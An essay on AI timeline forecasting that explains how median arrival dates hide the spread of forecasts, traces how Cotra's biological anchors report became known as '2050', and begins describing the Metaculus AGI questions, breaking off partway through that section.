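# Median dates in AI timeline forecasts and their influence on forecasters and policy

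## What does a median arrival date say, and what does it leave out?

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated milestone. The two most common milestones are artificial general intelligence (AGI) and transformative AI. AGI means AI that can do most of what people can do intellectually, though each forecaster sets the threshold differently. Transformative AI means AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Nobody knows when either will come, so a careful forecaster gives a probability distribution over many years, with a little probability on next year, more on the years after that, and some on the next century. Newspapers and policy papers usually report only a single year from this distribution.

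These headline years have come from several kinds of sources. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 biological anchors report derived dates for transformative AI from estimates of the computation it would need. The forecasting platform Metaculus combines its users' predictions of when AGI will arrive into one continuously updated forecast. Researchers have polled AI experts since the 1970s. In April 2025, a group of forecasters published the scenario AI 2027.

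The year people quote from a forecast is often the median, the date by which the forecaster sees a 50% chance that the milestone will have arrived. A forecaster whose median is 2040 would take either side of an even bet on arrival by 2040. The median alone doesn't show how early or late the milestone might plausibly come, or whether 2040 is itself a likely year.

### One forecast, several years

Suppose a forecaster describes the delay until AGI with a lognormal distribution, which suits waiting times because it starts at zero and has a long tail on the late side. The logarithm of the delay follows the ordinary bell curve, so the chance that AGI takes less than half the median delay equals the chance that it takes more than double. The median and a measure of spread called sigma (σ) determine the whole curve. With a median of 10 years and a sigma of 1, there is roughly a two-in-three chance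 that the delay is between 3.7 and 27 years, or within a factor of 2.7 of the median.

The peak of this curve, its mode, is at 10 × e^(−σ²), or 3.7 years. The mean, the average of all possible delays weighted by probability, is 10 × e^(σ²/2), or 16.5 years. A few very long delays raise the mean but not the median. A forecaster could therefore answer "about four years", "ten years" or "sixteen years" from the same beliefs, depending on whether they give the mode, median or mean.

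The interquartile range, from the 25% date to the 75% date, runs from 5.1 to 19.6 years away, and half of the probability lies outside it. The forecaster's median is ten years away, but they think AGI is very unlikely to arrive in the twelve months centred on that date, with a chance of about 4%. They give only about 7% to the fourth year, which contains the mode.

Now keep the median and cut sigma to 0.3.

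| | σ = 1 | σ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Median delay | 10 years | 10 years |
| Mode | 3.7 years | 9.1 years |
| Mean | 16.5 years | 10.5 years |
| Interquartile range | 5.1 to 19.6 years | 8.2 to 12.2 years |
| Chance of arrival within 5 years | 24% | 1% |
| Chance of a delay over 20 years | 24% | 1% |

For a minister deciding whether to prepare for AGI arriving within five years, the chance that it does is one in four under the first forecast and one in a hundred under the second, even though both have the same median.

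Comparing medians can hide disagreement, because forecasters sometimes share a median but differ on how likely much earlier or later dates are. Daniel Kokotajlo leads the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027. In the group's *AI Futures Model* (2025), he kept the new forecasting model's median as his own but widened the distribution on both sides. He gave a 9% chance of AGI by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance that there would still be no AGI in 2050.

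His forecast also shows how far a mode and a median can drift apart. Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, an essay on planning under uncertainty about AI, describes his distribution in early 2026 for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The peak fell in 2028, yet he gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. The median was 2030, and the range from the 10% date to the 90% date ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. (He has since moved earlier on at least one milestone. His median for AI so good at programming that an AI company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than give it up went from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).)

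The essay argues that shortening a forecast like this to "four years" would mislead almost everyone, because listeners would hear "between three and five years". They would also feel entitled to complain if nothing had happened by the named year. Forethought offers no measurements to support this observation about how people talk, but the difference between "three to five years" and "one to twenty-five" is large enough to matter even if only some readers make the mistake.

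### What has to arrive, and on what condition

A median date also means little until someone states the milestone. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) describes an earlier poll of 21 people at a 2009 conference on AGI. The 50% date was 2030 for a machine that could pass a third-grade school exam, 2040 for one that could pass the Turing test by seeming human in conversation, and 2045 for one that could do research worthy of a Nobel Prize. The same group gave all three dates, so the 15-year gap reflects the choice of milestone rather than disagreement among forecasters.

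The conditions attached to a forecast can move its date just as much. Müller and Bostrom told respondents to their survey to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption". The AI Futures Project had long left it vague whether its forecasts allowed for governments slowing AI down, and some of its forecasters had assumed no such slowdown. Its second-quarter update of 2026 specified that its dates assume AI advances as fast as is technically feasible. If a slowdown is possible, such a date is too early to be an even-odds forecast for the real world.

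The size of the error depends on the spread. If the lognormal forecast with sigma 1 assumes that nobody stops AI development, and the forecaster sees a 20% chance of a permanent halt, the overall median falls where the original curve reaches 62.5%, because 0.8 × 62.5% = 50%. That moves the median from 10 years to about 13.8. With sigma 0.3, it moves only to 11.

A median can also include the view that the milestone may never come, because "never" counts as later than every date. The median is still a date as long as "never" has less than half the probability, whereas a mean can't be calculated because "never" has no finite value. Researchers often leave such answers out. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, 4.1% of respondents chose "never" for the 50% date and 16.5% chose it for the 90% date, and the published averages excluded these answers. The omission can hardly change the 50% figure much,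 but it makes the late end of the forecast look more certain than the respondents' opinions were.

### Whose median?

People use "the median" for three different quantities, and only one of them is a person's own 50% date.

Another median date comes from a computer model. The modeller does not know the inputs exactly, so the model draws a value for each at random from a range, computes an arrival date, and repeats this thousands of times. The median is the date by which half of the simulated runs have reached the milestone. A quicker method is to set every input to its median and run the model once. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists this "arrival date with median parameters" separately from the median arrival date and warns that the two sometimes differ significantly. Several newspapers had compared an old modal year with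 a new run on median parameters and reported the difference as a change of mind.

A small example shows where the gap comes from. Suppose AGI requires two steps in succession, and the wait for each follows an exponential distribution, in which the chance of success stays the same from one year to the next. Each wait has a median of 10 years. Adding the medians gives 20 years, but the chance that both steps are complete within 20 years is only 40%. The true median of the total is 24.2 years. A lucky first step can save at most ten years against its median, whereas an unlucky one can cost thirty or fifty, so the good and bad luck do not cancel. Means do add up in this way, and medians in general do not. (There are exceptions. If a model multiplies independent lognormal inputs together, the median output is the product of the median inputs.)

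A modeller's own median can also differ from the model's. The AI 2027 team published a model of when AI would surpass the best programmers at AI companies, and one version had a median of December 2028. AI Futures Project later recounted that Eli Lifland, one of the team, gave 2030 as his own median because he expected the model to contain undiscovered mistakes. Forecasters call the first number the model output and the second an all-things-considered forecast. Both medians came from the same people at the same time, and a journalist could quote either.

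The last kind of median summarizes a group's answers. Müller and Bostrom invited about 550 people in 2012 and 2013, and 170 replied. They asked for the year by which each person saw a 50% chance of AI that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The median answer was 2040 and the mean was 2081. The mean was later because the answers were lopsided, like the lognormal curve. The form accepted years from 2012 to 5000, so answers could fall much further above the median than below it.

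The figure of 2040 is the median of the respondents' 50% dates. A different measure is the date by which the group as a whole gives AGI even odds, which researchers can find by averaging the respondents' probability curves and seeing where the average crosses 50%. Suppose three forecasters each expect a constant yearly chance of AGI, with medians of 8, 10 and 100 years. The median of their answers is 10 years, but the average of their curves does not reach 50% until 15.5 years, because the third forecaster assigns little probability to the early years.

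*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a forecast of this averaged kind. The survey team fitted a smooth curve to each of 1,714 sets of answers and took the mean of the curves. The mean curve gives a 50% chance by 2047 that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, but 2047 is not the year that the median researcher gave.

A technical choice that few readers would notice can change the range around a median date while barely moving the median. In *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues combined answers from a 2019 survey of machine learning researchers in two ways. They averaged the respondents' curves, and they also built a single curve from the median values of the two parameters that set each respondent's curve. Both methods put the 50% date close to 2060, but the second curve rose more steeply, so it gave less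 probability to very early and very late dates. Zhang and colleagues also point out that the type of curve they fitted always reaches 100% eventually, even if respondents think the event may never happen.

### Why a median can slip when nobody changes their mind

A date that keeps receding looks like a failed prediction. Sometimes it is one, but a median can recede for a duller reason.

Suppose a forecaster thinks that AGI, if it has not yet arrived, always has a 6.7% chance of arriving in the next year. The median arrival date is then about ten years away. If five years pass without AGI, the chance is the same and the median is still about ten years away, so a forecast of 2030 made in 2020 becomes a forecast of 2035 in 2025. The median moves only because the forecaster has ruled out the years that passed, without learning anything else about AI.

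Most forecasts do not have a constant rate, but their medians also move later, to some degree, as years pass without AGI. With the lognormal curve of sigma 1, ten years without AGI push the median from year 10 to year 19.6, the date by which the original forecast gave a 75% chance of arrival. With the narrower curve of sigma 0.3, the median moves only to year 12.2. A long slip may therefore reflect wide uncertainty in the original forecast that nobody passed on, rather than carelessness.

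Müller and Bostrom remark that predictions of advanced AI tend to cluster around 25 years away, whenever they are made. Honest forecasts would show this pattern if advanced AI had a constant 2.8% chance of arriving each year. The pattern would also appear if forecasters habitually chose dates near enough to interest people but too distant to embarrass the forecasters. We can't tell from the clustering alone which explanation is correct.

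A median date can move later simply because time passes and the event hasn't happened. If the chance of arrival is the same every year, the date moves about one year later for each year of waiting. The 50% date was 2058 in a 2016 survey of machine learning researchers and 2060 in a 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, who describe this as stability. Waiting alone would have moved the date by about three years at a constant rate, so a two-year shift is unremarkable. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* records a drop from 2060 to 2047 between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Waiting can only move a date later, so this drop must have another cause, whether new opinions or different respondents.

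### Anchoring, deference and the lost range

If people repeat a headline year often enough, it may influence other forecasts. The usual worry is anchoring, where people keep their estimates closer to a number they have already seen than its value as evidence justifies.

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman gave the classic demonstration of anchoring in 1974. They asked people to estimate quantities such as the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. Before each question, they spun a wheel of fortune in front of the participants to get a number between 0 and 100. The participants said whether the true figure was higher or lower than that number, then moved up or down from it to their own estimate. The median estimate was 25% among those who got 10 from the wheel and 45% among those who got 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

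People can also anchor on numbers they produce themselves. Tversky and Kahneman gave high school students five seconds to estimate a product. The median answer was 2,250 among students who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and 512 among those who saw the same numbers in ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320. The students apparently multiplied the first few numbers and then adjusted upward too little.

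This second kind of anchoring can affect forecast ranges. A forecaster asked for a 10% date and a 90% date will naturally start from a best guess and move outward, and may stop too soon. Tversky and Kahneman cited studies in which people gave ranges that should have contained the true value 98% of the time. About 30% of the true values fell outside those ranges, which they attributed at least partly to anchoring. So a forecaster's own median may have made the range too narrow even before any reader ignores the range.

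(The "anchors" of the biological anchors report have nothing to do with this bias. An anchor there is a reference quantity of computation. Cotra asked how much computation it took to "train" the human brain and, as Epoch AI explains in its guide to the report, considered six answers. One counts the computation in a single human lifetime up to maturity, and another counts everything since the first neurons evolved. The AI Futures Project uses the word in a similar way, for trends such as company revenue that help to set the values in its model.)

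Anchoring is harder to identify outside the laboratory. A wheel of fortune carries no information about the United Nations, so letting it influence an estimate is a mistake. A published median from someone who has studied AI for years does carry information, and moving towards it can be sensible. Adopting another person's forecast because one thinks they know better is deference. Kokotajlo openly deferred to others in the second-quarter update of 2026, when he had to estimate how quickly AI's boost to programmers' speed was growing. Staff surveys at the AI company Anthropic suggested a doubling time of about three and a half months, but he settled on five, partly because Lifland and another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, thought the growth was slower. He knew whose opinion he was using and why, and he could stop using it if he came to trust them less.

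Readers can also lose the range even when no one's forecast changes. Suppose an official who expects AGI in 2045 reads a report with a median of 2030 and an 80% range from 2027 to after 2050. She is deferring if she moves her guess to 2036 because she respects the report's author, and anchoring if she would have moved it just as far after seeing 2030 on a lottery ticket. She is doing neither if she still expects AGI in 2045 but writes in a briefing that "experts predict AGI in 2030", yet the briefing's readers will see only that one year.

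The three are difficult to tell apart from outside, since each leads more documents to mention 2030. Two forecasters may also choose the same year because they looked at the same evidence. To show anchoring, a researcher would need to know what people believed before they saw the number. The researcher would also have to either show them uninformative numbers or work out how much a reasonable person should have changed their estimate.

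## How did 2050 come to stand for the biological anchors report?

Ajeya Cotra wrote the biological anchors report at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI safety, and posted a draft on the forum LessWrong in September 2020. In her announcement, *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), she warned that many inputs were still in flux and that the conclusions were not yet the foundation's institutional view. She asked people not to share it widely "in a low-bandwidth way", such as by posting its main charts on Twitter. The report was 169 pages long, or more than 200 with its appendices. Epoch AI thought it likely that few people had read it all, so everyone else had to rely on summaries.

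### Six guesses at one number

Cotra's model estimates when somebody will be able to afford the computation to train one AI system that, copied many times, would count as transformative AI. Training means adjusting a system's internal numbers, called parameters, by trial and error over huge amounts of data. Researchers measure this computation in arithmetic operations. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took about 10²³ of them. Cotra needed the equivalent figure for transformative AI, and the human brain was the only general intelligence she could study.

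The neural network hypotheses, which get most of the weight in her forecast, start from the brain's speed. Her colleague Joe Carlsmith had estimated this at between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ operations a second. Cotra took the middle of that range, 10¹⁵, and assumed that an AI would need ten times as many operations to do the same work. She used existing neural networks to estimate that a system this fast would have around 10¹⁵ parameters, and experiments on smaller systems to estimate how much training data it would need. Multiplying these estimates together gives roughly H × 10³⁰ operations for training.

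H, the "effective horizon length", is how many seconds of experience the system needs before anyone can tell whether a change has made it better or worse. Someone playing a slot machine learns the result in a second, while someone founding a company may wait ten years. Cotra didn't know which case transformative AI would resemble and named the horizon as her largest source of uncertainty, so she used a short range (one second to 17 minutes), a medium range (up to about 12 days) and a long range (up to about 32 years).

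The lifetime hypothesis treats a human's growing up as the training run. In his summary of the report, Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022), Scott Alexander calculated that a brain doing 10¹⁵ operations a second for about 10⁹ seconds of childhood and youth does 10²⁴ in total, barely more than GPT-3 used. Cotra thought such a figure far too low, partly because human inventions rarely match nature's efficiency, and settled on a median of 10²⁸.

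For the evolution hypothesis, Cotra multiplied 10²⁰ animals alive at any moment by 10⁵ operations a second each and by the 10¹⁶ seconds since the first neurons, to get 10⁴¹ operations. This estimate treats every animal as a nematode worm, on the grounds that other animals would add a negligible amount. Under the genome hypothesis, an AI needs only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 750 million, but must learn from feedback that takes years to arrive.

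| Hypothesis | Median operations needed, with 2020 methods | Weight | Median affordable from about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% | 2028 |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10³² | 20% | 2038 |
| Genome | 10³³ | 10% | 2041 |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% | 2044 |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10³⁷ | 15% | 2055 |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% | after 2100 |
| More than any of these | | 10% | |

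The medians come from Epoch AI and the weights from Alexander. Epoch AI gives the short horizon 15% and the long horizon 20%, with the same total. The years in the last column are a rough reconstruction from Cotra's rounded inputs, not her own figures.

### From operations to a year

The medium-horizon hypothesis shows how the report calculates a year. It puts the requirement at 3 × 10³⁴ operations with 2020 methods. Cotra expected better algorithms to halve that number every two years, up to a thousandfold reduction, so the requirement falls to 3 × 10³¹ by about 2040 and stays there.

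Meanwhile, developers can afford more computation. A dollar bought about 10¹⁷ operations in 2020, and Cotra expected the price to halve every 2.5 years until it had fallen about a millionfold. She assumed that spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to a ceiling of 1% of the largest country's economic output. If the American economy grows by 3% a year from $21 trillion in 2020, the ceiling would be about $430 billion in 2044. A dollar would then buy nearly 8 × 10¹⁹ operations, so the largest training run could use about 3.3 × 10³¹, just enough to meet the requirement.

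Cotra gave each hypothesis a distribution of possible requirements spanning several powers of ten. For each year, the model calculates the chance under each hypothesis that developers can afford the requirement, multiplies it by that hypothesis's weight, and adds up the results. In 2050 the affordable amount is above the median requirement for the lifetime, genome, short-horizon and medium-horizon hypotheses, so each contributes more than half its weight, while the long-horizon and evolution hypotheses each contribute less than half. The total is about 47%.

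The full curve reached 10% in 2031, 50% in 2052 and 78% in 2100. It could never pass 90%, because Cotra reserved 10% of the weight for the possibility that all six hypotheses were much too low. Without this reserve, the median would have been about 2049. The most likely single years were 2038 to 2045, at a little over 2% each, so the mode came roughly a decade before the median.

In *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022), Cotra recalled that the two main figures she reported from this output were a probability of about 15% by 2036 and a median of about 2050. She had chosen 2036 to check a 2016 claim by Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, that transformative AI had more than a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years. According to Epoch AI, she rounded the median from 2052 to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. The rounded year was also very easy to remember.

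The model estimates when the computation will become affordable, but someone would still have to build the system. It also leaves out wars, regulation and other outside shocks. Cotra thought its probabilities were too high for early years, because developers would hit unforeseen obstacles, and too low for later ones, because researchers would have found other routes by then. Her overall forecast was still close to the model's figures for 2036 and 2050.

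The median depends heavily on the weights. The lifetime hypothesis alone gives a median before 2030, and the evolution hypothesis alone gives one after 2100. Alexander tried a milder variation in Cotra's spreadsheet. He raised the lifetime and evolution hypotheses to 20% each and dropped the genome hypothesis. He also cut the spending ceiling to 0.1% of output, slowed economic growth and the fall in computing prices, and sped up algorithmic progress. The median moved from 2052 to about 2065, and he remarked that the changes hardly mattered. But some of them moved the date earlier and others later, so the modest net shift is weak evidence of how much each one matters. The shift also made the wait, counted from 2020, about 40% longer.

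### Which numbers people repeated

Karnofsky, who headed the foundation behind the report, introduced it to general readers in August 2021 in *Forecasting transformative AI*, on his blog Cold Takes. He called it the forecast he found most informative, but warned that its many assumptions and uncertain estimates made it less reliable. In another essay, *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he gave his own probabilities for transformative AI, based largely on the report: at least 10% by 2036, 50% by 2060 and about two in three by 2100. His median was thus ten years later than the 2050 date that became attached to the report. He had lowered his probabilities somewhat because he thought people who expect transformative AI carry a burden of proof.

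Alexander opened his summary with 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, then went through the hypotheses, weights and trends. He left out the 2036 figure, though the 2031 figure also shows that an early date was possible. At the end, when he asked what he should now believe, he reduced the report to "2050-something". He compared this with 2040-something from Metaculus and 2060-something from a survey of AI researchers, and decided that it was about the average of what he already thought. He wrote that each of these forecasts probably had a complicated shape, but that he did not manage to keep such shapes in his head while reasoning.

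This is one writer's half-joking account of himself. Still, he knew the range, since he had just explained the whole distribution to his readers. He dropped it when he tried to combine the forecast with others, because single years are much easier to average than distributions.

Agreement between sources also made 2050 look more solid. Alexander noticed that four of Cotra's six hypotheses gave dates within twenty years of 2050, that the Metaculus median was 2052, and that the survey median was 2062. He found this both reassuring and suspicious. The sources may all have been near the truth, or forecasters may favour dates about thirty years away whatever method they use. (The Metaculus users could also have read Cotra's report.)

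Within a month of the draft report, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah published a summary titled *Forecasting transformative AI timelines using biological anchors* (Shah, 2020). One online bibliography's entry for the summary has an AI-generated abstract that mentions the computation of the human brain and the limits on investment, then concludes that AGI may appear around 2050. The abstract omits the report's range, weights and probability for 2036, and it replaces transformative AI with AGI.

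People who followed the debate closely knew that 2050 was a median. In a later argument over whether Open Philanthropy had based its grants on that date, one reader compared the forecast to life insurance. A 52-year-old American woman in 1990 had a median life expectancy that ran to about 2020, but nobody would tell her that she was going to die that year. About 5% of women in her position died by 2005.

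### The 2022 revision

Two years after finishing most of the report, Cotra published new personal probabilities. She now gave transformative AI a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036, 50% by 2040 and 60% by 2050. The shift in her median from 2050 to 2040 describes this change poorly, because her probabilities rose most for the earlier years that mattered to anyone making plans in 2022. The chance by 2036 had more than doubled, from 15% to 35%, while the chance by 2050 had risen only from 50% to 60%.

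Her main reason was that she now thought automating most of AI research would be enough, whereas in 2020 she had pictured a system that could do almost everything a remote worker can do, scientific research in particular. She expected the resulting systems to speed up everything else. If people were ten years from building an AI scientist without AI's help, and AI made the field ten times faster, the wait would shrink to one year.

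The lower bar also made short horizons more plausible. Cotra had assumed that a transformative system must learn new skills as efficiently as people do, and that training this ability would require long horizons. A system that writes code for AI experiments could do without it. She added an explicit hypothesis based on simply enlarging language models to about the size of the brain, with a horizon near one second.

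Other changes also pointed to an earlier date. A dollar bought nearly ten times as much computation in 2020 as Cotra had estimated. She expected profits from early AI products to draw more money into research. AI systems had improved on several tests faster than forecasters had predicted. But newer experiments suggested that large models need more data than she had assumed, and companies had been slower than she expected to turn language models into useful products.

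She also acknowledged social pressures. A big revision would make her earlier judgment look worse, which gave her a motive to move slowly, but most of her friends and colleagues already expected AI soon, which pushed her to move faster. She expected her new numbers to be volatile.

A reader calculated from these numbers that the chance of transformative AI rises by 15 points between 2036 and 2040, or 3.75 points a year, but by only 10 points between 2040 and 2050, or 1 point a year. The reader found this drop surprisingly steep. If transformative AI had not arrived by 2040, Cotra's figures gave it only a 20% chance of arriving in the next ten years, much lower than the reader would have expected.

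Cotra replied that a drop might be reasonable, because spending on training was rising fast from a low starting point and could not keep up that pace through the 2040s. The reader agreed that growth would slow eventually, but pointed out that nobody could be sure it would slow around 2040, and that this uncertainty should smooth the curve. Other readers found an earlier dip. Cotra had mentioned a 10% chance by about 2026, which left only 5% for the four years to 2030 and then 20% for the next six.

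These oddities suggest that Cotra judged each date more or less separately. She partly admitted this when she called the exercise stressful and the numbers rough. Readers could catch the problem only because she had published several probabilities and not just the median of 2040.

Zach Stein-Perlman announced the revision on the Effective Altruism Forum under the title *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040* (Stein-Perlman, 2022). A reader, Yonatan Cale, asked him to add "median" to the title, and perhaps the 15% chance by 2030, so that nobody would think Cotra considered the world safe until 2040. Stein-Perlman replied that his original title had included "median", but the forum's front page cuts titles off after one line, and the longer title left no room for "2040". He thought the year mattered more, so he kept "median" in the body of the post.

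People who shorten a forecast rarely record why, but this one was shortened to fit the width of a web page. Some short versions leave out the median. In the same bibliography that reduces Shah's summary to "around 2050", the abstract for Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* lists 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050, but no median.

### Can biology supply a date?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of AI safety research, rejected the whole method in a fictional dialogue, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021). His first example was the roboticist Hans Moravec. In 1988 Moravec estimated that the brain does about 10 trillion operations a second and predicted human-level AI for 2010, when he expected supercomputers to match that speed. Supercomputers reached it in 2008, but human-level AI did not follow.

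Yudkowsky argued that predicting when AGI will arrive requires knowing when the computing power available will match the computing power required. The amount available rises every year, and the amount required falls as people learn more about building AI. Forecasting that fall requires knowing how this knowledge will grow and how much hardware each level of knowledge demands, and nobody knows either. The brain is evidence only of how much computing power evolution needed, and evolution works nothing like an engineer. Yudkowsky added that the brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody concludes that AGI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts.

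In the dialogue, the character Humbali insists that a humble forecaster who knows nothing better should at least centre a wide distribution on Moravec's 2010. Yudkowsky replies that the method behind that number is so bad that the number should have no influence, however wide the range around it. In effect, he was accusing forecasters of anchoring. He also suspected that a long, careful report full of alternative calculations would lead readers to give it more authority. Yudkowsky declined to publish a median because he considered naming years harmful, but he admitted that his behaviour implied one well before 2050.

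Cotra's model allows for growing knowledge by assuming that the number of operations required halves every two or three years. Yudkowsky thought a steady halving could not represent the discovery of entirely new methods. If it could, he argued, someone in 2006 could have matched AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat top professionals at Go a decade later, with only 8 to 16 times the computing power it used.

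Carl Shulman, a researcher with ties to both sides, replied that computing power had driven most past progress, partly because researchers discover better methods once they have enough of it to experiment with. Paul Christiano, who had helped Cotra with the report, cited computer chess. With modern algorithms, a program could have won the 1995 world championship using about a fiftieth of the winner's computation, while modern hardware would have cut the cost by far more than a thousandfold. But Christiano conceded that the comparison reverses for the chess of 2015, because the old programs could hardly reach that level on any hardware. A multiplier can therefore describe how much less computation an existing ability needs, but it works badly for abilities that old methods cannot reach at all, such as those in a forecast of transformative AI.

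Karnofsky answered Yudkowsky in December 2021. He said he would take a forecast based on power consumption seriously if AI systems kept improving as they used more power and were now approaching the brain's consumption, as was true of computation. But he did not defend the model as a description of how AI would develop. He thought developers were unlikely to build transformative AI by blind trial and error in one enormous run, and he agreed that the model ignored important factors.

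Karnofsky's main defence was that the method bounds AI timelines without pinpointing them. He reasoned that by 2060 developers will be able to afford nearly the largest training runs anyone can imagine needing, and by 2100 as many operations as all animals in history have performed. He would be surprised if nobody had found a way to build transformative AI by then. He could sympathize with a forecaster who put the probability of transformative AI at 10% to 50% by 2036, 25% to 75% by 2060, or one in three to 90% by 2100, but he would struggle to understand a forecast outside these ranges.

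These bounds are so loose that a forecaster can satisfy all three with a median of 2036 or with one after 2100. They still support Karnofsky's practical conclusion that people should take the possibility of transformative AI this century very seriously. But they don't favour 2050 over other years, so a reader who accepts his defence has little reason to keep quoting that year.

### The same spreadsheet, a different year

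In a comment under Cotra's announcement, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the work on AI 2027, called the report the best thing anyone had written about AI timelines. He compared its model to those that climate scientists use, and thought everyone should derive their timelines from some variation on it. Karnofsky contrasted it with climate models, because they are meant to include every major influence on temperature and Cotra's model leaves out factors that are plainly important.

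Kokotajlo admired the report's structure but disagreed with its inputs. He thought transformative AI would need far fewer operations than Cotra estimated. Years later, he recalled that at the time he had changed each input in her spreadsheet to the value he considered more accurate and got a median of about 2030.

Yudkowsky took this as proof of his point. If the same model could produce 2030 or 2050 equally well, he asked, why not admit that people start with an intuition and then look for inputs that match it? Kokotajlo thought that playing with the model had instead changed his intuitions. He granted that people often fit models to what they already believe, that intuition was still central to his own work, and that he could not say exactly what had caused what.

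The exchange can't settle the matter, because Kokotajlo was relying on memory and does not seem to have written down a median before he opened the spreadsheet. Both men could be partly right. The model constrains its users, since anyone who wants a median of 2030 must say openly which inputs they reject. Kokotajlo did so, and others could then argue with him about the number of operations instead of the year.

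### Why the date now looks decades late

By 2026 most forecasters expected AGI much sooner than 2050. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander found that most of the report's premises had held up. Systems had kept improving as developers used more computation, and companies had built the huge data centres that Cotra's spending forecast implied. But he judged that her median was about twenty years too late.

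Transformative AI has not arrived, so Alexander measured the error against current forecasts, which he said ranged from the late 2020s to the 2040s. Cotra has also shortened her timeline, putting her median at 2031 or 2032, though for a less demanding milestone than the one in her report.

Alexander traced most of the error to one input, the rate at which algorithms improve. He drew on John Crox's 2025 assessment of a later version of the model by Tom Davidson, which included AI's help with AI research and had a median of 2043. Crox compared the inputs with Epoch AI's data on developments since 2020. Cotra and Davidson had expected "effective" computation, which counts both additional computing power and better algorithms, to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it had grown 10.7-fold. Computing power alone had grown 3.6-fold a year, somewhat faster than they expected, partly because companies trained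 their systems for longer. Better algorithms had made each operation about three times as productive every year, compared with a forecast of 1.3 times.

By a rough calculation, the faster growth rate moves the date from 2041 to 2031. The medium-horizon requirement of 3 × 10³⁴ operations is about 10¹¹·⁵ times GPT-3's 10²³. Starting from 2020, growth of 3.6-fold a year covers that gap in 21 years, and growth of 10.7-fold covers it in 11. Correcting only the rate for algorithms gives 2032 or 2033. Cotra's own median was later than 2041 because her trends eventually hit ceilings and some of her hypotheses require far more computation. Crox put Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's model and got 2030.

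Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on a study of image recognition. Between 2012 and 2019, researchers cut the computation needed to reach a fixed level of accuracy by a factor of 44, equivalent to halving it every 16 months. She assumed a slower halving time of two to three and a half years, depending on the hypothesis, because she thought progress would be easier on a narrow test than on general intelligence. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks, where researchers have more left to discover. The actual rate in leading AI systems works out to a halving every seven or eight months. Cotra wrote in the report that she had spent less time on this input than on any other major part of the model.

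According to the retrospective, the critics were partly right. Yudkowsky was right that 2050 was too late. He had expected researchers to find a new approach if the current one was too slow, but the current one improved faster than Cotra had forecast. The blogger Nostalgebraist had argued that the elaborate model really depended on one or two inputs. He concentrated on the falling price of computation and mentioned algorithms almost as an aside, although they turned out to matter most.

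Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organization Apollo Research, had objected in a 2022 review that Cotra gave the number of operations a wide distribution but entered the halving times for prices and algorithms as single values. Her curve therefore left out uncertainty about the speed of those trends, and it put the chance of transformative AI by 2030 at only 8%. Even readers who remembered the whole range, and not just 2050, were remembering one that was too narrow.

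## What do the Metaculus AGI dates measure, and how were they repeated?

Metaculus, a site where anyone can forecast an event and receive a score once the answer is clear, has hosted two questions about AGI since 2020. In 2022 their medians were about 15 years apart. In his essay that year on the biological anchors report, Scott Alexander put the Metaculus median at 2052 in one passage and at "2040-something" in another. He may have been reading two different questions.

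Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) opened in January 2020. Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), which sets a harder milestone, followed that August. People usually call them the weak question and the general question. Each defines its milestone by a list of tests that a single system must pass.

### Two lists of tests

To count as weakly general, a system must:

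- converse in text well enough to win the Loebner Silver Prize, which a chatbot contest offered to any program that judges could not tell from a person
- get at least 90% on Winograd questions, which take common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to
- reach the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data
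- explore all 24 rooms of the 1984 video game Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours of play

The general question requires a system to pass a two-hour Turing test in which judges try to expose the machine and can use images and sound. The system must also direct a robot to assemble a model car from written instructions, answer exam questions in dozens of subjects, and solve programming problems like those in job interviews.

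Both questions require one unified system, to rule out a bundle of specialized programs. The system should be able to explain its reasoning on an exam problem, for example, or report its progress in the game.

Today's models can easily do the mathematics and the pronoun questions. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 scored 700 out of 800 on SAT mathematics, and in 2016 a score of 600 was enough for the 75th percentile. But a model trained on much of the web could fail even with a perfect score, because it has probably seen more than ten SAT exams.

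Forecasters disagree about which of the other requirements is the obstacle. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that it is the conversation test, the only one of the four in which people try to expose the machine. On Manifold, a play-money prediction site, one trader bet "no" on *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* because of Montezuma's Revenge and the requirement for a unified system.

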